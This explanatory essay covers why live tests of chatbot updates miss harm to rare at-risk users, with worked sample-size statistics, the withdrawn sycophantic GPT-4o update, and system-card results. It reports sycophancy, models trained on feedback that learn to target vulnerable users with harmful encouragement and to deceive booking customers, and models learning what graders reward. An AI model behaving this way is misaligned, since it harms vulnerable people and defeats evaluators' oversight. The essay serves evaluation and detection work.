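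Language-model judges react to style. In *Safer or Luckier?* (2025), surface features such as an apologetic opening shifted the preferences of the most sensitive safety judges by more than 10%, although longer answers had little effect. Newer judges still have this problem. Across the twelve bias tests in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), the median 2026 judge changed about 10 of every 100 verdicts beyond what chance would explain, slightly more than GPT-4o did.

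Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that judges ranked two models in the wrong order when grading their answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judges' raw grades put it 12 to 13 points behind because they were much worse at grading Gemma's answers. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with the same error rates for both models increased Qwen's apparent lead to between 22 and 33 points. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the intervals were too wide to be useful. The most successful method started from human grades of each model's own answers and used the judge only to refine them. It correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead.

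Some evidence suggests that grading errors also differ between models in mental health conversations. In Bentley and colleagues' study, agreement between one judge and the clinicians was 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o but 0.71 for those with Gemini 3, though each figure is based on only 30 conversations. Human grading doesn't fully solve this, since Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists also disagreed by different amounts depending on the model. One psychiatrist looked for a reminder that the chatbot was an AI, so a candidate model could get a better grade from that psychiatrist just by adding one.

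OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced undesired responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65% in live traffic. The company uses the same written guides to teach its models and to track their performance, so a new model might learn features that the automated graders reward without improving as much for users. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesired responses from the updated model than from GPT-4o, which supports a real improvement. But the two percentages have different baselines, so comparing them can't establish whether the automated graders overstated the improvement.

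In a live test, the model can also affect what users write. A candidate model that responds to hints of despair by asking directly about suicide will prompt some users to state their intentions. The classifier will then find more at-risk users in the candidate's group, even if the number of people in crisis is the same and they are receiving better care.

Fiedler recommends measuring a judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model, reporting both with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when they differ between models. In a live test, people therefore have to label replies from both the current and the candidate model without knowing which model wrote them.

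## How can a model do better on average and still harm a small group?

The average effect is a weighted sum. If every user belongs to exactly one group, each group contributes its share of users multiplied by the effect on that group:

average effect = (share of group 1 × effect on group 1) + (share of group 2 × effect on group 2) + …

Suppose that a candidate model raises the share of satisfied users by 0.5 percentage points among the 99.93% who are not at risk, and lowers it by 20 points among the 0.07% who are (both effects are invented). The average effect is:

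(0.9993 × 0.5) + (0.0007 × −20) = 0.49965 − 0.014 ≈ 0.486 points

With 800 million weekly users, about 4 million more people in the larger group would be satisfied and 112,000 fewer in the at-risk group, but the average would reflect only the net gain. The average would still rise by 0.43 points even if every at-risk user had been satisfied and then stopped being satisfied. A 20-point loss among at-risk users would cancel out the gain only if they made up about 2.4% of all users, 35 times their assumed share.

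In the sum, one person's better recipe can also make up for another's worse answer about suicide. A developer who releases a model because average satisfaction rose accepts that trade, perhaps without noticing. Counting only undesired responses removes the offsetting gains, but the overall rate is still tiny. If the rate among at-risk users doubled from the illustrative 10% to 20%, the share of all users who received an undesired response would rise from 0.007% to 0.014%.

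A group's weight in the average depends on what the developer averages over. If at-risk users each sent ten times as many messages as other users, their weight in an average over messages would be about 0.7% instead of 0.07%. In an average over ratings, people who never rate don't count.

Averages can hide large differences. Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, according to figures that the software developer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. A developer who looked only at the overall rate would miss these higher ones. The figures describe existing conversations and don't measure the effect of a new model.

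### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

The best-documented case of a harmful model doing well in live tests is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that engineers had built many versions of it with slightly different training recipes. OpenAI kept the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations and tried them on some of its users. Users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, OpenAI considered the rate at which people returned each day or week an important measure of success.

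Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and said it felt off. The team thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI described a vaguer warning, saying that some testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had to choose between good test results and its testers' doubts. It released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

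The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. That night, to reduce the flattery, it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the withdrawal.

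In that statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a later account, it said the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, but together seemed to have weakened the main training signal that had held sycophancy in check. One change rewarded the model for responses like those that had received a thumbs-up. OpenAI also used thumbs-up ratings to judge live tests, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well in them whether or not its answers had improved.

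### A missing measure, or too few users?

OpenAI's explanation that its live tests lacked the right signals is convincing, because HH's flattery was not rare. It appeared in ordinary conversations, and users noticed it within days. If OpenAI had graded a random sample of replies for sycophancy, even a fairly small test would probably have revealed the problem.

A few months later, OpenAI did measure sycophancy in live tests. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that in early live tests of GPT-5's main model, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paid users than with the most recent GPT-4o. These figures come from a random sample of replies and don't establish that at-risk users were better off. They do show that a live test can measure sycophancy once the developer has a way to grade it.

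A lack of statistical power may have been a second problem, though there is no direct evidence of this. Even if OpenAI had been searching conversations for signs of distress at the time, its small test might have included too few at-risk users to compare the versions. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5 system card that emotional dependency and distress are particularly hard to measure, partly because they appear to be uncommon. Testing more users might therefore have helped OpenAI detect those harms if it had been looking for them. Otherwise, it would only have made OpenAI more certain that people liked HH.

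It is also unclear why HH pleased people in the live tests but annoyed so many after its release. People may enjoy flattery at first and tire of it after a few days, which would fit OpenAI's admission that it had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Or the people who complained in public may have been a minority whose dislike barely affected the averages. OpenAI did not publish results for different groups of users, so the episode does not show that a gain for most people hid a loss for a few.

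The choice of comparison was another weakness. OpenAI replaced HH with a version called GG, which it had released in late March. Chief executive Sam Altman said "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. If the current model already encourages delusions, a live test shows no difference when a candidate does so equally often, and an improvement when it does so slightly less often. A developer also needs to know how often each model gives undesired responses, and whether either rate is acceptable.

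Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't have caused crises that began before its release or long after its withdrawal. We also can't tell from these cases how many people would have had a crisis with a less flattering model.

### When the people who are harmed approve

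In the worked example, at-risk users were less satisfied with the candidate model, so a developer could have found the problem by looking at their ratings separately. But suppose the candidate validates their delusions and they like it, so their satisfaction rises by 5 points instead of falling by 20. The average effect would then be 0.503 points, slightly more than if the candidate had not affected them at all. The subgroup effect would also be positive, so checking it would only strengthen the case for release unless the developer also measured something other than approval.

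Experiments suggest that people can approve of replies that make them behave worse. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that was more willing to disagree, assigned at random.

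People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the chatbot's responses 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. People were assigned to the chatbots at random, so the difference between the chatbots caused these effects. However, the experiment used fairly minor conflicts by design and measured intentions rather than actions. It is good evidence that people can approve of a chatbot that doesn't benefit them, but it does not show how a person in a psychotic episode would react.

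Other studies suggest that the preference for agreement is common but has limits. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with a third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

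In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated their satisfaction with an assistant designed to be objective at 3.76 on average, compared with 4.41 for an ordinary one. But they had about the same number of exchanges per discussion with each, so a test that counted only messages would have missed their preference.

The participants in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) were harder to flatter. They preferred neutral or affirming replies to critical ones, but gave lower ratings when the validation became excessive. This drop seemed smaller in some conflicts about personal relationships. The lower ratings for excessive validation would help explain the public reaction to HH, and they suggest that ratings detect obvious flattery more easily than moderate validation of a mistaken belief.

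Sharma and colleagues found that real users of Claude gave thumbs-up ratings at above-baseline rates to conversations with "disempowerment potential", their term for the risk of distorted beliefs, or of value judgments or actions that don't reflect a person's own values. This held for all three kinds of risk and across topics, so the pattern does not simply reflect more generous ratings in conversations about, say, relationships.

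This is only a correlation. Nobody randomly assigned people to more or less disempowering replies, and each rating covered a whole conversation, which may have been helpful in other ways. Someone who asks for a verdict on a partner and gets one may also be easier to please than someone who asks for help with difficult code. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the ratings could reflect a real desire to defer to an AI, which would not always be harmful. A live test could help separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to models that differ in how readily they give such verdicts.

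Anthropic also investigated whether this apparent preference carries over into training. Developers often train chatbots with a preference model, which scores replies as human raters might. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used a preference model to select the best. Selecting more strongly for high scores did not substantially change the share of disempowering replies. The preference model did not reward such replies as strongly as users' ratings might suggest, but it did not reliably penalize them either.

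Usage can also rise with harm. In the 19 chat histories in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, conversations continued for more than twice as long on average after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages, whether the user or the chatbot had written it. Such messages may keep people talking, or people may write and receive them when they are already absorbed. In either case, a developer who measured success by the number of messages would have rated some of the most troubling conversations as the best.

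### Can training on user feedback single out vulnerable people?

If a developer trains a model to win users' approval and a few users approve of harmful replies, the model might learn to give harmful replies only to those users. This would be especially hard to notice in a live test, because most users would get good replies and the few who got harmful ones would be pleased with them.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced this behavior in a simulation, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one setting, the users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs. Most gave good ratings to sound advice, but a minority gave them to encouragement to give in. The text describing each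 user contained clues about which group the user belonged to.

Even when only 2% of the users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognize and encourage them while still giving the rest appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original. Adding safety examples to the training did little to reduce the behavior but improved the scores on those tests, which could have given a developer false confidence. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in a simulated booking service, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking customers out of booking.

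The users were simulated, and their ratings assumed that some people reward harmful encouragement. The 2% is also about 29 times the 0.07% in the worked example. Williams and colleagues showed that targeting can emerge without anyone intending it, but they did not show that any released chatbot targets users.

Meta has since tested training on feedback from real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Llama partly to win heart reactions, which users of the Meta AI chatbot can add to a reply. Each version then answered at least a million prompts in a live test. The version trained most strongly for hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, a rise from about 0.1% to about 0.128% of replies. In offline evaluations, the same version scored 16% lower on helpfulness, and its safety score also fell.

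The largest gains in hearts were in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where emotionally dependent users might be concentrated. The model became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions, which someone in distress might have needed. It also sometimes said goodbye for no reason, probably because people often add a heart to a farewell. Han and colleagues broke down their results by type of conversation but not by whether users were vulnerable, so they did not establish whether the change harmed vulnerable users.

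More recent simulations suggest that whether a model singles people out depends on what it can learn about them. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), simulated users rewarded a small model according to how its replies made them feel. Some wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. The researchers varied the share of these users from 0% to 50%, then tested the model on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts. Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault in half of them.

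When training included information about what each user wanted, the model mostly learned to target users who wanted validation. It later sided with almost everyone who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with other people. When training left out this information, the model became more lenient with everyone. For each additional 10 percentage points of validation-seeking users in training, it sided with posters who were at fault 3 to 4 percentage points more often. Asking for an honest opinion did not measurably reduce this effect. The model could still distinguish people who were at fault from those who were not as well as before, but it sided with both more readily. Standard tests of sycophancy and empathy again failed to detect the change.

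This research used one main model and simulated users, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a commercial chatbot. If the effect were the same size, hidden validation-seekers who made up only 0.07% of users would raise undeserved agreement by less than 0.03 points. But the experiments with human participants suggest that far more than 0.07% of people like validation. Ordinary users' feedback could therefore make a chatbot more agreeable to everyone, including people with delusions.

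These two patterns require different checks. A developer can detect a general rise in undeserved agreement by grading a random sample of replies, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. To detect targeting, it has to examine replies to the people the model might target. Even a general rise can hurt some people more than others, since an agreeable reply can do more harm to someone who believes the neighbors are spying through the walls than to someone who is proud of a mediocre poem.

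## How many users would a test need to detect a rise in rare harm?

If at-risk users are only 0.07% of all users, a live test must be very large to include enough of them to compare how two models respond to them. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the current model gives an undesired response to 10% of at-risk users in a week and the candidate model gives one to 15%. Among all users, the rate rises from 7 to 10.5 per 100,000.

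### The sample-size formula

The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of users needed in each group:

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the true rate of undesired responses with the current model and p₂ the true rate with the candidate. The rate measured in a group of n users varies by chance, with a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The variance of the difference between the two measured rates is the sum of their variances, and its square root is the standard error. At the usual 5% threshold, a measured difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For 80% of tests to pass that threshold, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors above it, for a total of 2.8. Setting the true difference equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives the formula. *Online Controlled Experiments for Personalised e-Commerce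 Strategies* (Liu and Chamberlain, 2018) derives a more general version that also works for outcomes other than yes or no.

In the example, the formula gives:

n = 7.84 × 0.000175 / 0.000035² ≈ 1,120,000

The developer would need about 1.1 million users in each group. For 90% power, it would need 1.5 million. A one-sided test, which looks only for a rise, would need about 880,000.

With 100,000 users in each group, the developer would expect 7 undesired responses from the current model and 10.5 from the candidate, and the test would have about 13% power to detect the difference. The formula is only approximate for such small counts, and an exact test would have less than 10% power. With the same number of users, the developer would have about 79% power to detect a rise in the thumbs-up share from 20% to 20.5%. The developer would probably learn that the candidate was slightly more popular,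 but not that the candidate gave 50% more undesired responses. Among the 560,000 weekly ChatGPT users who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in 2025, a rise from 10% to 15% in the share receiving an undesired response would affect 28,000 more people each week.

The table shows how the requirements change with the size of the rise. In every row, the current model's harm rate among at-risk users is 10%.

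| Rate with the candidate model | Users needed per group | Power with 100,000 users per group |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 23.5 million | 5% |
| 12% | 6.2 million | 7% |
| 15% | 1.1 million | 13% |
| 20% | 336,000 | 33% |
| 30% | 112,000 | 75% |

To detect a rise half as large, the developer would need three to four times as many users. In the first row, the power is barely above the 5% false alarm rate, so the test would be almost useless.

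For outcomes this rare, the precision of the comparison depends mainly on the number of undesired responses in the data. A group of 1.1 million users would receive about 78 such responses from the current model or 118 from the candidate. If at-risk users were half as common, the developer would need twice as many users to collect the same number of undesired responses.

### Why the number of at-risk users matters most

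Nearly all of the 1.1 million users in each group are not at risk and, in this example, can't receive an undesired response. If the developer could identify the at-risk users and compare only them, the rates in the formula would be 10% and 15%:

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.05² ≈ 680

The test therefore needs about 680 at-risk users in each group. If 0.07% of users are at risk, each group needs about 970,000 users to include that many. Comparing all users takes slightly more, 1.1 million per group, because chance differences in how many at-risk users each group contains also affect that comparison. If 0.22% of users were at risk, the upper estimate when suicidal intent is included, about 310,000 users per group would be enough.

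Liu and Chamberlain describe the same difficulty in online shopping. They wanted to test a chat window that opened only after a customer had viewed three or four products. Including customers who never qualified to see the window would dilute its measured effect, but excluding them might leave too few customers to detect it.

Dilution is much worse for an outcome that any user can have, such as a thumbs-up. In an earlier example, 20% of at-risk users gave the current model a thumbs-up and none gave the candidate one, which lowered the overall share by 0.014 percentage points. A developer would need about 128 million users per group to detect that overall drop. With 100,000 per group, it could usually detect the drop among at-risk users by looking only at the roughly 70 in each group, since it would expect 14 thumbs-up for the current model and none for the candidate.

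Classifier errors increase the number of at-risk users needed. Using a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity for undesired responses, the developer would measure rates of 12.5% and 16.25% instead of 10% and 15%. It would then need about 1,370 at-risk users per group, twice as many as it would without these errors, even if it could identify at-risk users perfectly.

A test with two groups of 1.1 million users would be large but possible for a company of OpenAI's size, since it would include less than 0.3% of 800 million weekly users. A chatbot with one million weekly users has about 700 at-risk users in a week. Even if its developer split all of them between the two models, it would have only about a 50% chance of detecting the rise. Running the test for longer would help if different people showed signs of crisis each week, but if they were mostly the same people, the extra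 weeks would mainly add conversations with users already in the test.

### What can a developer conclude from zero failures?

Suppose a test has 70 at-risk users in the candidate's group and none of them receives an undesired response. The true rate could still be well above zero. If the rate were p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent cases would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

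(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This approximation is called the rule of three because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 70 users, it gives an upper limit of about 4%. At a rate of 4%, over 22,000 of ChatGPT's 560,000 at-risk users would receive an undesired response each week.

Zero failures among 70 at-risk users would still be useful evidence. If the candidate's true failure rate were 10%, the same as the current model's, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than one in a thousand. The developer could conclude that the candidate was probably better than the current model, but not that its failure rate was below 1%. To support that claim, the developer would need about 300 at-risk users with no failures, which means testing about 430,000 users in total. To support a claim of less than 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 at-risk users with no failures, or 4.3 million users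 in total.

With very few cases, even a perfect result can't rule out a high failure rate. For the seven at-risk users expected in a group of 10,000, seven good outcomes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 35%. (This figure comes from the exact equation because the approximation is inaccurate for so few cases.) The upper limit also rises if the classifier misses failures. If it detects only 80% of them, zero detected failures among 70 users would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

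### Many messages from one person

Counting messages instead of users does not solve the problem, because replies to the same user are not independent. If 70 at-risk users each have 20 sensitive exchanges with a chatbot, there are 1,400 replies to grade, but each user's 20 replies concern the same beliefs and often come from the same conversation. A chatbot that has accepted a user's delusion in one reply is more likely to build on it in the next.

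Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if replies to the same person are no more alike than replies to different people, and 1 if they are identical. When each person contributes m replies, the variance of the measured rate is larger than it would be for independent replies by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation

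With 20 replies per person and a correlation of 0.3 (an invented value), the design effect is 6.7, so the 1,400 replies provide about as much information as 209 independent ones. If the correlation were 1, they would provide no more information than 70 independent replies.

Ignoring the correlation produces false alarms. In this example, the developer would calculate a standard error about 2.6 times too small. If it compared two identical models, it would find a significant difference about 45% of the time instead of 5%. Liu and Chamberlain mention a related problem with product recommendations, which link customers who see the same items. Research on Facebook data found that such links raised the false positive rate.

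The problem is worse in practice because some people write far more than others. One very heavy user in the candidate's group, like those in the 19 chat histories described earlier, could account for more undesired responses than all the other at-risk users combined, and random assignment could as easily have put that person in the other group.

The simplest solution is to count each user once, by whether they received at least one undesired response. This matches how the test assigns people to models, but it treats someone who received one undesired response the same as someone who received 200. To keep that distinction, a developer can calculate an average for each user and base the standard error on differences between users.

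### Why variance reduction helps little

Experimenters often make live tests more sensitive by removing variation unrelated to the new version. One popular method, CUPED, uses each person's behavior before the test to predict the outcome, then adjusts for the prediction. Liu and Chamberlain also describe methods that use machine learning for the prediction, or that divide similar users into groups (strata) and remove the differences between the groups.

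These methods work well when past data predict the outcome. If the correlation between the past data and the outcome is r, the adjustment multiplies the variance by 1 − r². For the number of days on which someone uses a chatbot, the correlation might be 0.7, which would roughly halve the number of users needed. Undesired responses are much harder to predict. Even if 30% of the people who received one last week received another this week, which would be a strong pattern for such a rare event, the correlation would be only about 0.3. The adjustment would then remove only 9% of the variance, and the developer would still need about a million users per group.

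Knowing in advance exactly which users were at risk would reduce the required number of users only from 1.1 million to 970,000. The developer could place every at-risk user in a separate stratum, which would eliminate chance differences in the number of at-risk users between the test groups. But most of the uncertainty comes from which at-risk users happen to receive an undesired response. Real predictions of who is at risk would be less accurate, so they would reduce the required number by less.

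### Why significant results from weak tests exaggerate

When a weak test produces a significant result, the measured effect will usually be too large. In the test with 100,000 users per group, the true difference is 3.5 undesired responses per 100,000 users, and the standard error is about 4.2. A measured difference has to be at least 8.2 to be significant, which is more than twice the true difference. If the current model's group had the expected 7 undesired responses, the candidate's group would need 17, which would look like a rise of 143% when the true rise is 50%.

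On average, significant results in this test would overstate the difference about threefold. About one in fifty would make the more harmful model look safer. The web page test that Kohavi and colleagues examined had about 3% power, so its 337% improvement is probably exaggerated in the same way.

The same problem affects apparent improvements. A developer that tries several candidates in small tests and releases the one with the fewest undesired responses is partly selecting for luck. It should expect that model to do worse after release than it did in the test. If the developer publishes the percentage reduction from the test, the figure may be far too high even if the model is safer. Measuring the chosen model again in a new test avoids this bias.

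### OpenAI's live tests of GPT-5.1

OpenAI published live-test results on sensitive conversations when it released GPT-5.1 in November 2025. They appear in the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), which describes the models' safety testing. OpenAI warned that the measurements had "wide error bars" because undesired responses are extremely rare and its live tests are relatively small. It presented the results as a very early signal of possible improvements or regressions.

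The results cover three categories: mental health, emotional reliance, and self-harm and suicide. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* defines the mental health category as conversations with signs of isolated delusions, psychosis or mania. Emotional reliance means unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. The table compares each model with its predecessor, which for Instant is the October 3 version. The last column gives the share of replies in offline evaluations that did not break OpenAI's rules.

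| Category | Model | Live test | Statistical confidence | Offline evaluation, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | Instant | Slightly better | Low | 94.4% → 88.3% |
| Mental health | Thinking | Slightly better | Low | 46.6% → 68.4% |
| Emotional reliance | Instant | Worse | Low | 98.6% → 94.5% |
| Emotional reliance | Thinking | Better | High | 81.2% → 78.5% |
| Self-harm and suicide | Instant | Neutral | Low | Intent: 89.3% → 90.9%; instructions: 94.3% → 95.0% |
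| Self-harm and suicide | Thinking | Better | Low | Intent: 95.9% → 95.8%; instructions: 97.9% → 95.0% |

Only one of the six live results, the improvement in emotional reliance for Thinking, had high confidence. OpenAI did not publish the number of users, the rates or the confidence intervals, so outsiders can't calculate how large a change each comparison could have detected. The neutral result for Instant on self-harm is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed.

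The live and offline results clearly disagreed in two cases. Instant did slightly better on mental health in the live test but worse offline, and Thinking did the same on emotional reliance. The results disagreed less sharply on self-harm, where Thinking improved in the live test but scored lower offline on self-harm instructions. OpenAI called Instant's offline declines in mental health and emotional reliance slight, but the share of failing replies doubled in mental health, from 5.6% to 11.7%, and almost quadrupled in emotional reliance, from 1.4% to 5.5%.

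Chance could explain the disagreement over Instant and mental health. In the example with 100,000 users per group, a candidate whose true rate of undesired responses was 50% higher than the current model's would still produce no more of them in the test almost one time in four. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the one over Thinking and emotional reliance, because the live result had high confidence. But OpenAI made at least six live comparisons and did not define high confidence. If the threshold was the usual 5%, six independent comparisons of identical models would produce at least one significant difference about a quarter of the time.

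Both kinds of result could also be correct, because they describe different conversations. OpenAI's offline evaluations use difficult, near-worst-case conversations, which are typically very long and already contain undesired replies from older models. Live tests include more ordinary conversations and capture changes in how people behave with the new model. A model could do better in a typical conversation about loneliness and still do worse in a long one that has already gone wrong.

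The choice of baseline also matters. In both kinds of test, GPT-5.1 Instant did worse on emotional reliance than the October version but better than the August 15 version. The August version passed the offline mental health evaluation only 25.1% of the time. Comparing GPT-5.1 only with the August version would have hidden the decline since October.

OpenAI released both models and said it was investigating emotional reliance further. It continues these measurements after launch, when there are far more conversations to examine. It uses the results to decide whether it needs more protections, such as sending sensitive conversations to a safer model. But by then, at-risk users everywhere are already talking to the new model. Unless OpenAI keeps a random share of users on the old one, it also loses the control group it needs to separate the model's effect from changes in who uses ChatGPT and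 why.

### Live-test results in later system cards

OpenAI's later system cards provide less detail about live tests of sensitive conversations. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2 in December, has no live results for the three categories, but it does include a live measurement of deception, such as lying about which tools the model had used or inventing citations. GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive 1.6% of the time, significantly less than GPT-5.1. Behavior that common is much easier to compare between models. To detect a 50% rise, from 1.6% to 2.4%, a developer would need about 4,800 independent replies from each model.

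Three system cards from 2026 briefly mention sensitive conversations in live tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports no observed increase in undesired responses about self-harm, although the model's score in the standard offline evaluation had fallen from 92.3% to 89.5%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports no observed increase in any of the three categories.

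The third statement concerns the August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 9.9% of replies broke OpenAI's rules, up from 3.3% for the previous model, a statistically significant increase. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that OpenAI again saw no increase in any of the three categories in the live test. OpenAI promised to investigate the difference between the two results, as it had for GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5.

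None of these statements includes the number of at-risk users, the number of undesired responses or a confidence interval. The simulated users are deliberately adversarial, so the fault in GPT-5.6 Sol may be much rarer in real use. The live test may also have been too small to detect it. In the worked example, detecting a tripling from 10% to 30% would require 112,000 users per group. If OpenAI's test was that large, its result would be fairly good evidence against a tripling, but much weaker evidence against a rise to 15%. If a test has 13% power to detect such a rise, three such tests have about a two-in-three chance of all missing it.

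For GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI instead replayed past conversations to estimate how often the new model would break its rules (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026; *GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports improvements in mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm in offline evaluations, but gives no live-test results for those categories.

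## How are effects on small groups estimated?

Statisticians call the effect on users who share certain traits a conditional average treatment effect:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Y(1) is the outcome a user would have with the candidate model, Y(0) is the outcome the same user would have with the current model, and X is the set of traits recorded before the test. The formula gives the average difference between the two outcomes among users whose traits are x. If X records only whether someone's earlier conversations showed signs of crisis, there are two such effects, one for users with signs and one for everyone else. If X also includes age and language, each combination of traits has its own effect and contains fewer users.

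Each user's outcome is observed under only one of the two models. But assignment is also random within any group defined by traits users had before assignment, so the difference in mean outcomes between the two models' users in that group is an unbiased estimate of τ(x).

### A subgroup chosen in advance

The simplest method is to name the subgroup before the test, then compare the models among its members. A live test with 100,000 users per group includes about 70 at-risk users in each. If both models give an undesired response to 10% of them, the margin of error at 95% confidence is:

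1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9/70 + 0.1 × 0.9/70) ≈ 0.10

The estimated effect would be zero, with an interval of about ±10 percentage points. That interval would range roughly from eliminating undesired responses to doubling them. To narrow it to ±2 points, the developer would need about 1,730 at-risk users per group, which would mean enrolling 2.5 million users per group unless it deliberately enrolled more people at risk. The more elaborate methods below can't overcome this limit, because they all use data from the same 140 people.

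### Testing whether two groups differ

An interaction test examines whether the candidate model affects two groups differently. It subtracts one subgroup effect from the other:

interaction = τ(at risk) − τ(not at risk)

Developers can easily go wrong if they don't test whether the effects on two groups differ. If the thumbs-up share rises significantly among most users but does not change significantly among at-risk users, the two effects may still be the same, because the at-risk estimate is so imprecise. Suppose 20% of users in both groups give a thumbs-up. The standard error of the effect is about 0.2 points for the 99,930 users who are not at risk and 6.8 points for the 70 who are. The standard error of the difference between the two effects (the interaction) is then also about 6.8 points, so the estimates would have to differ by more than 13 points for the difference to be significant.

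Differences in effect between groups, called interactions, are hard to detect even when the groups are large. If a developer splits its users into two equal halves, the standard error of the difference between the halves' effects is twice that of the average effect, so detecting a difference as large as the average effect takes four times as many users. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2023) reanalyzes an experiment on campaign speeches in Kenya's Rift Valley. Mentioning land rights seemed to help the politician 25 to 50 points more among people who felt insecure about their land than among others, but even interactions this large were statistically significant only when the researchers combined all their data.

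For safety, the subgroup effect usually matters more than the interaction. If a candidate model made replies worse for everyone by the same amount, the interaction would be zero even though at-risk users would be worse off.

### Partial pooling

Partial pooling makes noisy estimates more stable by pulling each of them toward the average of similar groups. The noisier the estimate, the further it moves:

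pooled estimate = w × (group's own estimate) + (1 − w) × (average of similar groups)

w = (variance of true effects between groups) / (that variance + squared standard error of the group's estimate)

Suppose a developer tests a candidate model in ten languages, with 70 at-risk users per model in each. In one language, 14 at-risk users receive an undesired response from the candidate and 7 from the current model, a rise of 10 points with a standard error of 6. The average rise across all ten languages is 1 point, and the developer estimates that the true effects vary between languages with a standard deviation of 3 points. The weight on this language's own result is then 9/(9 + 36) = 0.2, and the pooled estimate is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 points. If the standard error were 0.6, the weight would be 0.96 and the estimate would stay close to 10 points.

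Pooled estimates are closer to the truth on average, and they keep a developer from overreacting to whichever language happens to look worst. But if the candidate really handled crises badly in that language, pooling would hide much of the harm by shrinking a correct estimate of it to less than a third of its size.

The choice of comparison groups therefore matters. At-risk users in other languages or in earlier tests of similar models are reasonable choices. All other users are a poor choice, because pooling would pull the estimate toward the average effect, and at-risk users are studied separately because the effect on them may differ from that average. With only a few groups, the developer also can't estimate well how much the true effects vary, so the weight used in pooling is uncertain.

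### False findings from many subgroups

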